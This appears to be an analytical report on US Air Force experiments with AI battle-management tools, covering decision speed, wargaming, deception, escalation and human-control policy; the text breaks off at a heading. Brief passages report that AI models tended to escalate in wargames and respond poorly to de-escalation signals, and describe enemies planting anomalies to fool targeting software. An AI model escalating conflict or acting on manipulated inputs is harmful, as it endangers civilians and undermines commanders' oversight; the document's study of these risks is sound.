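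Improving the least accurate tool would do the most to increase the share of valid plans. The only validity scores from 2025 are about 70% for one vendor's matching tool and 97% for the best course-of-action tool. If those scores held up in a chain, and a tool for the first step were right 90% of the time, 61% of the final plans would be valid. Raising the matching tool to the 90% that Ohlund thought possible would increase that share to 79%. Making the course-of-action tool perfect instead would increase it only to 63%.

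Ranked lists offer some protection, because if the matching tool's first choice is unworkable, the next tool can build a plan around the second. A ranked list does not help with a mistake in the first step, such as a wrong time window, because every option on the list will be based on that mistake.

A person can also stop an error from spreading. Someone who caught and corrected half of the errors after each step would raise the chain's accuracy from 73% to about 86%. But three checks of three minutes each would lengthen the 18-minute cycle in the table to 27 minutes and reduce the overall speed-up from 3.3 to 2.2.

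### The experiment that joined the tools

The Air Force first tried such a chain in May 2026, at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), a two-week experiment in Las Vegas. It covered the same three subfunctions as the 2025 sprints. Six companies and ShOC-N's own programmers built the tools. Each simulation used three microservices, one for each subfunction, that different teams wrote, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

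The crew saw the same display whichever companies' software was running behind it. This was a useful change from the first sprint, where each team designed its own interface and a good display could have made up for a poor algorithm. The shared display also let the organisers replace one tool and keep the other two, so they could measure how much that tool contributed. But the number of combinations grows quickly. If there were two tools for the first subfunction, two for the second and three for the third, there would be 12 possible chains. The Air Force has not said how many it tried or how their results differed.

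Space Force members, called Guardians, worked in the crew alongside airmen, and four allied nations sent observers. DefenseScoop reports that no American service other than the Air Force had taken an active part in a ShOC-N experiment before. Including Guardians was a modest test of the Transformational Model, whose developers claim that the same decisions arise wherever forces fight. Henley reports that First Lt. Abby Warner, from an electromagnetic warfare squadron, found that the air battle managers' focus on tempo and on revising plans quickly "mirrors what Space Force needs". Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth of the cross-functional team went further and called the software "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. MASH could not show that, because those services had not yet joined the crew.

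The Air Force's accounts mention the speed of decisions and the volume and quality of the plans, but give no measurements of them. The closest thing to a result for the whole decision is a remark by Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and completed five or six with the tool. If he meant five or six in the same amount of time, each took about 8 to 12 minutes.

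This is the most useful speed figure from any of the experiments, because it describes people using software on a complete task. By the speed-up formula, a fivefold improvement is possible only if the tools take over steps that used to fill at least 80% of the time. Sochia's team would have had to spend at least 40 of its 50 minutes on work that the software could do almost instantly. That is plausible for a tasking made up of the three subfunctions that the tools covered, but there are thirteen subfunctions in all.

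There are several reasons not to rely on the number. It is one officer's recollection, and some of the gain may have come from his team's week of practice. Sochia also said that the tool supplies "the data and accurate options to complete" the additional taskings, so people may still have had work to do on them. And completing more taskings in an hour doesn't necessarily mean completing each one sooner. A crew that works on six at once and finishes them all after an hour has completed six times as many as a crew that finishes one, but the missile truck has still had an hour to drive away.

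Ohlund told DefenseScoop that "initial trends strongly mirror our previous successes" and showed a significant acceleration. Initial trends do not include the size of the effect, and they may change as analysts finish checking the data. MASH could have shown how much time a crew saves from start to finish and how many of its final plans are valid, but the Air Force does not appear to have published fuller results by early December 2026.

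### Competing tools and harder problems

In September 2026 the Air Force described another two-week DASH sprint in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, which gives neither the sprint's dates nor its subfunction. It was probably the sprint on posturing and sustaining assets that the Research Laboratory had planned for July, since Ohlund says participants had to weigh trade-offs, which the laboratory had asked the companies' software to do.

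A program that the Research Laboratory calls an orchestrator connected the companies' tools, as it had at MASH. It passes data from one tool to the next and lets the organisers swap tools without rebuilding the rest. If one company's software lists an aircraft as a "jammer" and another's recognises only "electronic attack", the second may show no jammer available. The companies therefore have to share an ontology, an agreed set of terms for things and the relations between them. A bad translation between tools would add a source of error that tests of each tool alone would not reveal.

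The government owns the orchestrator, the software that connects the tools. Kevin McFarland, who manages the project at the Research Laboratory, says that this frees the Air Force from "a single vendor's closed architecture". If one company owned the orchestrator, it could make its rivals' tools difficult to plug in or charge for every change. The orchestrator lets the Air Force replace the weakest tool in a chain, which is the cheapest way to improve the whole. Integration still costs money even when vendors compete, because somebody at the laboratory has to maintain the orchestrator and the shared terms.

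The laboratory also supplied software that scored the runs as they happened, both with and without the vendors' tools. Ryan Hilliard, who leads the laboratory's command and control research, said vendors and operators could see "process execution metrics" for each trial. If the software scored both kinds of run the same way, the Air Force should now have the comparison missing from the 2025 announcements. It has not released any numbers from that comparison.

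Instant scores help programmers find faults, but programmers can also learn from them what to aim for. If the software mainly records how long each part of the process takes, as the phrase suggests, a team could raise its score by making its tool faster even if the plans got worse. Hiding the scores from vendors until the end in a few runs would guard against this.

Schultz, who now commands ShOC-N, said that the scenarios reflected geography and logistics and included changes to the rules of engagement during a run. Such changes are hard for a chain of tools to handle because they can affect more than one step. If a new rule forbids jamming near a civilian airport, the matching tool has to drop the jammer and the planning tool has to discard everything it built around that aircraft. Software that updated only the last step would go on offering plans that the rules no longer allow.

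Ohlund said that the sprint had focused on game theory and that the team was moving to "complex, ambiguous problems" that have no perfect answer. Plans for such problems are much harder to score. Suppose a commander can put all the tankers at a forward base, which supports 20 flights a day, or 4 if the enemy attacks the base. Spreading the tankers out supports 16 flights a day, or 12 after an attack. The forward base supports more flights on average only if the chance of an attack is below one third. Two evaluators who disagree about that chance may disagree about which plan is better, even though both plans are valid. The validity scores from the third sprint would therefore be of little use here, and the Air Force has not explained what replaces them.

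The change of subject fits the speed-up formula. Once software builds a plan in a minute, much of the remaining time probably goes to weighing alternatives. A tool that helped with that could shorten a part of the cycle that the 2025 tools did not address.

### From a prototype to an operational tool

In January 2026 Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the third sprint's tools was ready for operations. He sounded more confident a few weeks later in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026), which quotes him as saying that the 2025 sprints asked whether AI was ready, whether industry had tools "ready to go today", and how much development they still needed. He added that "all of the hypotheses" had turned out to be true, although the last question has no true or false answer. The two interviews are easiest to reconcile if he meant that the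 approach works and the products need more development.

Before real use, a tool that did well in Las Vegas would need approval to run on classified networks, a step the sprints avoided. Somebody would then have to prepare the real data for it and test it again. The programmers who sat behind the operators at the sprints would need security clearances to do the same there. If every correction needed new approval, they could no longer fix a fault overnight.

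The tool would also need a larger system to connect to, and crews who know how to use it. Tucker (2026) argues in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

Ellsworth says that the team designed the framework from the start to move validated software securely to classified networks. The Air Force's buyers of command and control systems have a team that looks for opportunities to do this, and its chief, Col. Rowland Cardoni, says that the sprints have let it "project transition opportunities" for the DAF Battle Network. These are plans, and the Air Force does not appear to have announced that it has fielded any DASH tool or awarded a production contract for one. Because the companies are anonymous, one could have won a contract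 without outsiders connecting it to DASH.

One company, Raft, has said publicly that it demonstrated its StarSage software at a DASH sprint, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. Raft says the software processed simulated radar, data link, chat and voice feeds, generated BattleEffects and assigned tasks to friendly aircraft under human oversight. Its account does not mention a resulting contract.

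Other American services have tied their prototypes more openly to purchases. In November 2026 the Space Force chose three companies to build competing versions of a command system for electromagnetic warfare, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Picks Three Companies for SEWOL C2 Prototyping*. The companies share about $10 million, have three months, and know that one of them will build the operational system. The Air Force has not announced that any DASH sprint will lead to a similar contract.

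The Army is further along than the Air Force. Over about a year it took its Next Generation Command and Control software from prototypes to soldiers in two infantry divisions, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). In October it announced contracts worth $93.6 million over one year for nine companies to write applications for the software. These applications run on a shared data layer that a group of companies including Raft built first. The Air Force's sprints have concentrated on the applications, which may be why some of the companies in Las Vegas spent their short coding time combining data sources.

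## What speed is worth against an opponent

An enemy makes decisions too, so the value of the sprints' results depends on how much they would help against one. In Brown's release on the Transformational Model, Claude predicts that efforts like it will determine whether the United States wins or loses future conflicts. His prediction assumes four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence from the experiments |
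|---|---|
| Software produces more options, sooner | The Air Force reports figures from all three 2025 sprints |
| Battle managers then decide sooner | The Air Force gave one figure, for the first sprint; later evidence is participants' recollections |
| Forces then act sooner | The Air Force says it measured the speed of the kill chain at a 2024 event, but gives no figures |
| The enemy then does worse | The Air Force has assumed this |

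The published results compare crews and software on the same side, but decision advantage is a lead over an opponent. If an enemy staff plans in 5 minutes, cutting an American crew's time from 20 minutes to 10 still leaves the enemy ahead.

The enemy may also be getting faster. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed this kind of software in *AI for Military Decision-Making*. They report that Russia already relies on algorithms, in a highly formulaic way, to determine courses of action, and that the Chinese army has asked for proposals for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions.

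### Boyd's loop

The idea of winning by deciding faster comes largely from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who wanted to explain how fighter pilots win. As Daniels (2021) describes in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Boyd divided a pilot's decision cycle into four parts: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, using training, experience and culture. Boyd held that a pilot who completes this loop faster than the opponent can dominate the fight. If one pilot turns left and then right two seconds later, an opponent who needs three seconds to respond will be reacting to a turn that is already over.

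HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, traces the development of Boyd's theory from a 1976 essay to a 1995 briefing and concludes that he came to see orientation as the most important part of the loop. He thought the real advantage lay in disrupting how the enemy understood events, and speed was only one way to do that. By this standard, the sprints timed the parts of the loop that are easiest to time. A crew could produce a plan for the missile truck in one minute and still misunderstand why the enemy had parked it there.

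White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that automation is replacing the loop with "predict-act", in which a commander sets a confidence threshold in advance and the system acts whenever a prediction passes it. Automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles, already work roughly this way. The DASH tools do not, because a person chooses among their recommendations. White nevertheless thinks software that offers courses of action with confidence levels is moving commanders towards approving actions in advance. One reader replied that fusing sensor data into a single picture improves observation but may bypass orientation, the part Boyd cared about most.

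### The case for speed

Finney told DefenseScoop that a war against a near-peer, an opponent of roughly equal strength, would involve a great many objects and targets. Finney also complains in Henley's release on the first sprint that current systems put the whole burden of complex decisions on people.

Saturated crews are a strong argument for the software because their backlog keeps growing. Suppose a new problem arrives every five minutes and a crew needs ten minutes for each. After two hours, 24 problems have arrived and the crew has dealt with 12, so the next one will wait two hours before the crew starts on it. If software cuts the work to four minutes per problem, no queue forms. The crew works only two and a half times as fast, but it answers that next problem in four minutes instead of 130.

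Speed also matters when targets move. If the truck is equally likely to leave in any minute, the chance that it is still there after t minutes is

e^(−t/m)

where m is its average stay in minutes. Take the earlier illustration in which faster planning cut the time from report to order from 60 minutes to 42. If such trucks stay for 30 minutes on average, the chance that one is still there when the order goes out rises from 14% to 25%. If they stay for five hours, it rises only from 82% to 87%, and if they stay for five minutes, both chances are close to zero. The gain is largest when the delay and the target's stay are about the same length.

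Ohlund gives another reason in Henley's release on the third sprint, saying that a large set of plans is a way of "ensuring options remain open as the situation develops". The software is useful here because it lets the crew decide later. If planning takes 19 minutes, a crew has to start at least 19 minutes before the jamming aircraft must take off, using whatever it knows then. If planning takes one minute, the crew can watch the truck for another 18 minutes first.

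Supporters of speed outside the Air Force make a broader argument. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, Australia and its partners cannot outbuild or outspend China, so they need to make confident choices while the adversary hesitates. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that advantage is shifting towards forces that can coordinate air, sea, land, space and cyber actions at computational speed.

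### Delays that planning software cannot remove

Daniels doubts that a model of one pilot works for a whole force, in which many people run loops of different lengths and depend on each other. A battle manager with a plan ready may still have to wait for a reconnaissance report, a commander's approval or an aircraft. If news of the truck arrives every 30 minutes, it will be 15 minutes old on average when the crew needs it, so even a plan made in one minute will be out of date from the start. Probasco and colleagues point out that even friendly units may not transmit their positions accurately if their communications are poor.

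The supply of weapons also limits the value of speed. A force with 12 missiles and 30 targets will run out of missiles sooner if it decides faster. The Strategist's argument partly addresses this problem, because a force with few missiles gains the most from choosing targets well. But that is a reason to make better decisions, which may or may not be faster.

Software can sometimes work around these delays by planning before new information arrives. A crew could have one plan ready in case the truck stays and another in case it moves, with the jammer already in the air. White describes this as a shift from reacting to anticipating. This preparation uses fuel and ties up aircraft, so it is worthwhile only when the software has correctly predicted the likely cases.

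### Fast decisions that are wrong

Daniels also argues that quicker decisions are not necessarily better, and that acting at the moment of greatest advantage over the enemy may be more useful. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to match the speed and number of decisions to the risks and to the quality of their tools. They cite the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy allows to fire on its own only under strict conditions.

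Suppose that in 100 cases a slow method destroys the right missile truck 30 times and hits a civilian vehicle once, while a fast method destroys the right truck 50 times and hits a civilian vehicle four times. The fast method destroys 20 more of the right trucks but hits three more civilian vehicles, so it is the better choice only if hitting a civilian vehicle is less than about 6.7 times as bad as destroying the right truck is good (20 ÷ 3). A commander who considers one strike on a civilian vehicle worse than letting seven missile trucks survive should prefer the slow method.

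The Air Force's best reply is that speed and quality both improved in the third sprint, so commanders may not have to choose between them. But the validity score counted every invalid plan equally, whether it would have wasted fuel or killed civilians, so a tool could score higher than a crew and still make more of the worst mistakes.

Another reply is that crews can use the time they save for judgement. Zall told DefenseScoop that he wants the machine to do most of the computing so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. That may well improve the decisions, but time spent on judgement does not help a crew act sooner. Probasco and colleagues also warn that organisations tend to respond to faster tools by expecting their people to "do more with less", which would also use up the saved time.

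### Deception

White says that an enemy could plant "synthetic anomalies" in the software's sensor data to provoke a predictable response, and that models trained on past events can miss an unprecedented tactic. Probasco and colleagues add that some uncertainty cannot be removed. They compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's in rock, paper, scissors.

Speed can help either side when the enemy uses decoys. Suppose the enemy puts out one real missile truck and nine identical fakes. An unaided crew has time to send missions against three of the ten, which gives it a 30% chance of targeting the real one. A crew with software sends missions against all ten, so it is certain to target the real one. Both crews use an average of ten missions for each real truck they target. The faster crew is better off if it has ten missions to spare, but if it has only five, the software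 makes it easier to use them all up.

A more subtle opponent could study how the software chooses. If it always sends the nearest fighters, a well-placed decoy could draw them away from the tankers.

The risk of deception is a reason to test the software against someone who is trying to fool it, but not a reason to prefer unaided crews, who also fall for decoys and have habits that an enemy can learn. White proposes standing teams that attack their own side's systems, filters that alert commanders to possible deception, and a higher confidence threshold in a tense peacetime crisis than in a fast defensive battle. The published accounts of the 2025 sprints do not describe an enemy who tried to fool the tools.

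### Two fast sides

If both sides speed up, they may gain no advantage over each other, and both have less time to notice a mistake. Suppose each side takes 40 minutes to respond to an apparent attack and needs 15 minutes to recognise a false alarm. If both cut their response time to ten minutes, they remain evenly matched, but each will now respond to a false alarm before recognising it.

White fears an "algorithmic flash war", in which a sensor fault triggers one nuclear power's automated response and that response triggers the other's. He draws the comparison from the stock market, where competing trading programs drove prices down so fast on 6 May 2010 that roughly a trillion dollars in value disappeared within minutes. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which the speed of machine decisions led to quicker escalation, and the machines responded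 less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at the Hoover Institution, discusses why AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended.

Escalation is a risk even if humans make every decision to fire. An earlier CSET paper describes how a flawed system could give decision makers bad information and lead them to escalate by accident. It adds that leaders who discover an enemy has compromised their software might escalate deliberately, because they no longer know which of their forces they can rely on.

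These scenarios mostly concern crises between nuclear powers and systems that act without human involvement, so they apply only loosely to a tool that suggests an escort for a jamming aircraft. A person choosing from the tool's list can decline to act. That protection weakens if commanders believe the enemy's software will beat them unless they choose at once, and the promise of decision advantage encourages that belief. White proposes making restraint the default, so that the system takes a defensive posture or waits when it is uncertain.

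### Testing the outcome

The direct way to test the last step is to play battles to a result. Two friendly teams would receive the same forces and orders, but only one would have the AI tools. Their human opponents could hide, lie and change their plans, and would not know which team had the tools. The organisers would count tankers lost, targets destroyed, missiles spent and civilians harmed, then swap the tools between the teams and play again.

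The Mitchell Institute used part of this design in a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035. The game had about 60 participants and split the American side into two teams with different mixes of forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. Giving the teams the same aircraft but different software would test decision advantage.

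The closest published comparison with and without AI comes from the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by instructors and students who took part, describes an exercise on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers spent three days planning a campaign against a peer adversary in the Indo-Pacific, then used a language model to play out their plans. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. The AI-assisted officers also identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative paths the campaign could take), and in the sixth turn the model flagged a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed.

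The exercise shows that AI can help a staff examine a plan more thoroughly, but it does not show that the plan would win. The model generated both the enemy's reactions and the results of each turn, so the officers were not playing against a thinking opponent. They repeatedly had to correct it, for example by raising the enemy's lethality when it underestimated the size of missile salvos. The turn count is also hard to interpret, because the two groups may have played the nine turns together, which would put 32 officers on one side of the comparison. The article equates the nine turns with 900 manual ones because the group ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. But those trials all share one model's assumptions, so they are not equivalent to 900 separate games.

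Goecks and Waytowich also played machine-made plans to a result in StarCraft II, but against a mostly static enemy.

Playing enough games with human players is difficult. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 93 games with the tools and 93 without to show reliably that the tools raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. At two weeks a game, that would take more than seven years. Measuring forces lost instead of games won would reduce the number of games, but researchers would still need more than a handful.

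Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official for strategy and requirements, said in January 2026 that a wargame typically takes six months to a year to prepare (Heckmann, 2026). The Air Force is therefore developing WarMatrix, a cloud-based wargaming system that uses AI. *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the original request to industry called for up to 10,000 simulations for every decision. Under that request, AI agents would represent every entity and could play against each other or against people. According to *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026), the goal is to run simulations 10,000 times faster than real time, so that a day of war would take under nine seconds.

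The Air Force first used WarMatrix in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people played more than six moves, each representing 24 hours. The event evaluated the wargaming system, and the Air Force announced no comparison of teams with and without decision tools.

WarMatrix could be used to test how much faster planning helps against an opponent. According to DSEI Gateway, Lawhead wants to run many variations of a game, automate the judging and adjust the settings for each capability. If decision time were one of those settings, analysts could run the same game with 20-minute and two-minute planning and compare the results, then give the enemy the faster planning too. Air Force Futures, the directorate developing WarMatrix, also oversees the team that runs DASH, so the two projects could work together within one directorate.

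On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the Air Force planned to give AI tools to both the friendly and enemy sides in its wargames. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, quotes him as saying that the tools for exploring courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side". Using them on both sides would address the weakness of comparing a faster American crew with an enemy who doesn't adapt. Niewood also admitted that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". He suggested that AI personas of commanders might help, but cautioned that adversaries may think differently and have different guardrails.

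His caution applies to any simulated test of decision advantage. Probasco and colleagues report that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based only on physics. A simulator can calculate a missile's range accurately, but its designers have to guess how an enemy staff will react when its plans start to fail. Running the simulation thousands of times would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct a bad guess. A smaller number of games against human opponents could show whether the simulated enemy behaves anything like a real one.

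## Who decides, and under what rules

The officers who run DASH agree that a person will make the final decision, but they describe two different jobs for that person, which Ohlund explained to SIGNAL Media. A human "in the loop" helps to create the decision. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes, triages, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions".

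In debates about weapons, "on the loop" usually means that a person supervises a machine that will fire unless the person stops it. As Ohlund uses the term, the machine waits for the person to choose, which gives the person more control.

### From shaping the options to picking one

In the missile truck example, a battle manager in the loop might tell the software to compare jamming the radar with moving the tankers, forbid it to take fighters from the northern patrol, reject the first results and ask for more. A battle manager on the loop sees that the software has ranked the truck third among ten problems and put jamming first among the responses. They can accept that plan, choose another or refuse them all.

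Triage matters as much as the choice of plan. The saturated crew receives 24 problems in two hours and has time for only 12, so the software's ranking determines which 12 it never reaches. Nobody decides to skip those 12, even though a person makes the final decision on every problem the crew does reach.

Finney told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". This commitment has no time limit, but it covers only the final decision, so the Air Force could keep it while leaving all the earlier work to software. Claude told reporters, according to Breaking Defense, that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that the plans are viable and make the decision. He was explaining the errors in the second sprint, so the need for checking might shrink as the tools improve. Both statements are interview remarks, not rules.

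The right arrangement may also differ between subfunctions. The Air Force might, for example, let software rank effectors but keep a person closely involved in deciding whether something should be a target. Ohlund says the Transformational Model is good at showing which tasks the computer will do or support and which people will do. The Air Force does not appear to have published such a division. Ohlund expects the work to help future leaders decide where to limit machines on moral and ethical grounds, but says "we are not there fully".

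### What an operator can question

Zall told DefenseScoop that battle managers would keep their normal tools while a combination of services worked "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them", meaning that operators would hardly notice the services. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, requiring that relevant personnel be able to understand and audit a weapon's technology and data sources.

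A battle manager can still question anything on the screen. One who knows that a tanker has just landed can reject a plan that relies on it, and can ask why jamming ranks above a cyber tool if the software displays the reasons for its ranking. It is much harder to question an option the software discarded, a weight a programmer chose, or a report that never reached the system.

To offset human biases, somebody has to decide which preferences are biases. Mucheberger's habit of thinking first of the RC-135 may be one, but another operator might prefer that aircraft because satellite reports arrived late last week. Suppose the software scores the RC-135 at 80 and a satellite at 74, then subtracts 10 points from the RC-135 to correct for habit. The satellite comes first, 74 to 70. An operator who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the satellite is first because it suits the task better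 or because the software applied a correction.

Software can also offset a bias by adding options that people tend to forget, without lowering the familiar option's score. Zall's phrase "a rich set of options" suggests he has this method in mind. An operator can challenge it more easily, because the familiar option stays on the list with its original score.

### One plan on its way to approval

Suppose that at 1:40 the software offers three ways to deal with the truck: jam its radar from an aircraft, disable the radar with a cyber tool, or move the tankers. According to the Mitchell Institute (2023), battle managers do not need to hold command authority themselves, but they must manage activities consistently with the commander's authorities. The battle manager can order the jamming or the tanker move if the commander has given the crew control of the jammer, its escorts and the tankers.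 If the jammer belongs to another commander's mission, someone more senior has to release it.

Air battle managers have no authority over space or cyber effects, so another commander has to approve the cyber plan. Ohlund wants computers to prepare such options so that the crew can present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander", as he says in Henley's release. Finding that commander and getting an answer takes time. If approval takes 40 minutes, it arrives at 2:20, ten minutes after the jamming has to begin, and the crew cannot use the plan even if the software wrote a technically valid one in seconds.

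A useful ranking would therefore include who has to approve each plan and how long that usually takes. The crew could then request the cyber tool early and send the jammer in the meantime. Commanders can also delegate authority in advance. *Chennault Event #3*, a report from the LeMay Center, the Air Force's doctrine centre, recommends delegating authority over cyber operations to forces that have lost contact with headquarters and giving them cyber rules of engagement for those periods. Its example is defensive, and permission to attack an enemy radar would probably be harder to delegate.

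According to Henley, a Guardian led the integrated crew in the sprint that the Air Force described in September 2026. The Guardian's space expertise should improve the options, but expertise alone does not give a crew member the authority to order a space effect.

The software can use the rules of engagement to remove forbidden plans, such as bombing the truck near the village. The person who approves a plan must then check it against the rules in force at that moment. If the rules change at 1:50, a plan that complied at 1:45 may need a new decision, even if the jammer is already in the air.

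Madison and colleagues explain that in the US Army, military lawyers review the rules of engagement and commanders are responsible for compliance. As an example of human error, they cite a 2015 attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which American forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital for a Taliban target and killed 42 people. The forces had poor intelligence and failed to identify the target properly. Better software might have flagged the hospital, but a person approving a plan built on the same bad information could easily have made the same mistake.

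### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

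An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find potential targets, alert the operator to them and rank those the operator has selected, provided the operator keeps control of the selection.

These functions resemble what the DASH tools do, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes cyber capabilities. Whether it covers planning software therefore depends on how that software connects to weapons:

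| Arrangement | Does the directive apply? | Special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tool recommends plans and a person orders them | Probably not | No |
| Software in a weapon system suggests targets and an operator selects them | Yes | No |
| A weapon system selects and engages targets by itself | Yes | Usually, before formal development and again before fielding |
| A cyber tool acts on an enemy system | No | No |

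The DASH tools fit the first row. The uncertainty comes from the term "weapon system", which the directive takes from a separate Pentagon dictionary. Weapons that carry out a machine-made plan may still fall under the directive. A homing missile, for example, can be a semi-autonomous weapon, so the person who orders its use must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement regardless of who or what wrote the plan.

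The directive requires realistic tests of weapons against adversaries who adapt, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and monitoring after fielding. A planning tool outside the directive doesn't have to meet these requirements, although it may determine which target the operator sees first. The directive also does not make clear whether a battle manager who accepts the top recommendation after two seconds has really selected the target.

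On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

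People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated for that reason. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the term include software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would not cover a DASH tool that waits for a person's choice. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a tool that only recommends a strike. CSIS also wants the armed forces to start experimenting with more autonomy now.

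In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents, and he listed targeting recommendation tools alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

The current directive allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The provision would make little difference to DASH, because it is a planning tool that doesn't need the review and therefore wouldn't need a waiver.

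### Broader AI policies

Other policies do cover planning software, but they are less specific about human decisions. Trump's memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An agency could meet that definition by correcting the software after a bad result, without having a person approve each plan beforehand.

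The Pentagon also has six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how ten AI projects applied them. The projects included tools to improve tactical decisions, the category closest to DASH. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

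Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so it gives a rough picture. But the tenets are also weak as formal policy. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that they are in a memo and are "not a department instruction". The office that teaches people about them had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

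The Pentagon has been stricter about AI-generated code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats such code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety, and teams must record which models they used. These rules would apply if a company used AI to write part of a planning tool for the department, but the Pentagon does not appear to have issued a comparable instruction for the battle plans that such a tool produces.

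Companies have little power to limit how the military uses their AI through their contracts. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A vendor that wanted a person to help shape every plan would probably have to persuade the Pentagon to require it.

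### Whether final approval is enough

The best argument that final approval is enough is that commanders already work this way. A general usually chooses from options a staff has prepared. If software prepares them instead, the general still chooses and remains accountable for the choice. Taking part in every step would also take much of the time the software saves. If a crew receives a problem every five minutes and spends five minutes shaping the options for each, it has no time for anything else.

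Madison and colleagues, who favour AI in command systems, argue that human approval alone may not be enough. Under the principle of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons, a person must understand the situation, not just press a button on a computer's cue. They think the principle should also apply to software that recommends military decisions. Otherwise, they warn, people may end up merely supervising its output, which would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

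Commanders use briefings to control the work of their staffs and subordinates. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain their plans in detail, including the risks and the resources they need. The commander can interrupt to ask what they considered and rejected. Software can produce a similar explanation, but its well-written restatement of the intent is weaker evidence than a subordinate's that the plan follows from that intent.

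The comparison with a staff also leaves out how the staff's role changes. When people prepare the options, they use a good deal of judgement before the general sees the list. If the battle manager also moves "on the loop", supervising the software, then the software writes the list, the battle manager approves it and the general chooses from it. Both people have approved the plan without asking whether the list should have been different. This objection seems stronger than the comparison, at least for decisions that could kill civilians or start a wider conflict.

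Before the battle, commanders could set the objectives, the permitted targets, the restrictions and the weights that the software uses to rank plans. This would let them shape the options without slowing every decision. During the battle, the display could show the best option that the software rejected and the reason, which a battle manager could read in a few seconds.

A commander's instructions to the AI work best in situations the commander foresaw. Weights chosen to protect a tanker route may produce bad plans once the tankers have left, and a crew that mostly approves recommendations may be slow to notice.

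## Whether people catch errors in machine-made plans

Requiring a battle manager's approval stops a bad plan only if the manager has time to check it, knows enough to see the fault and is willing to reject it. The Air Force has not published how many invalid plans the operators in the sprints accepted or rejected, so most of the evidence comes from other experiments.

### Time

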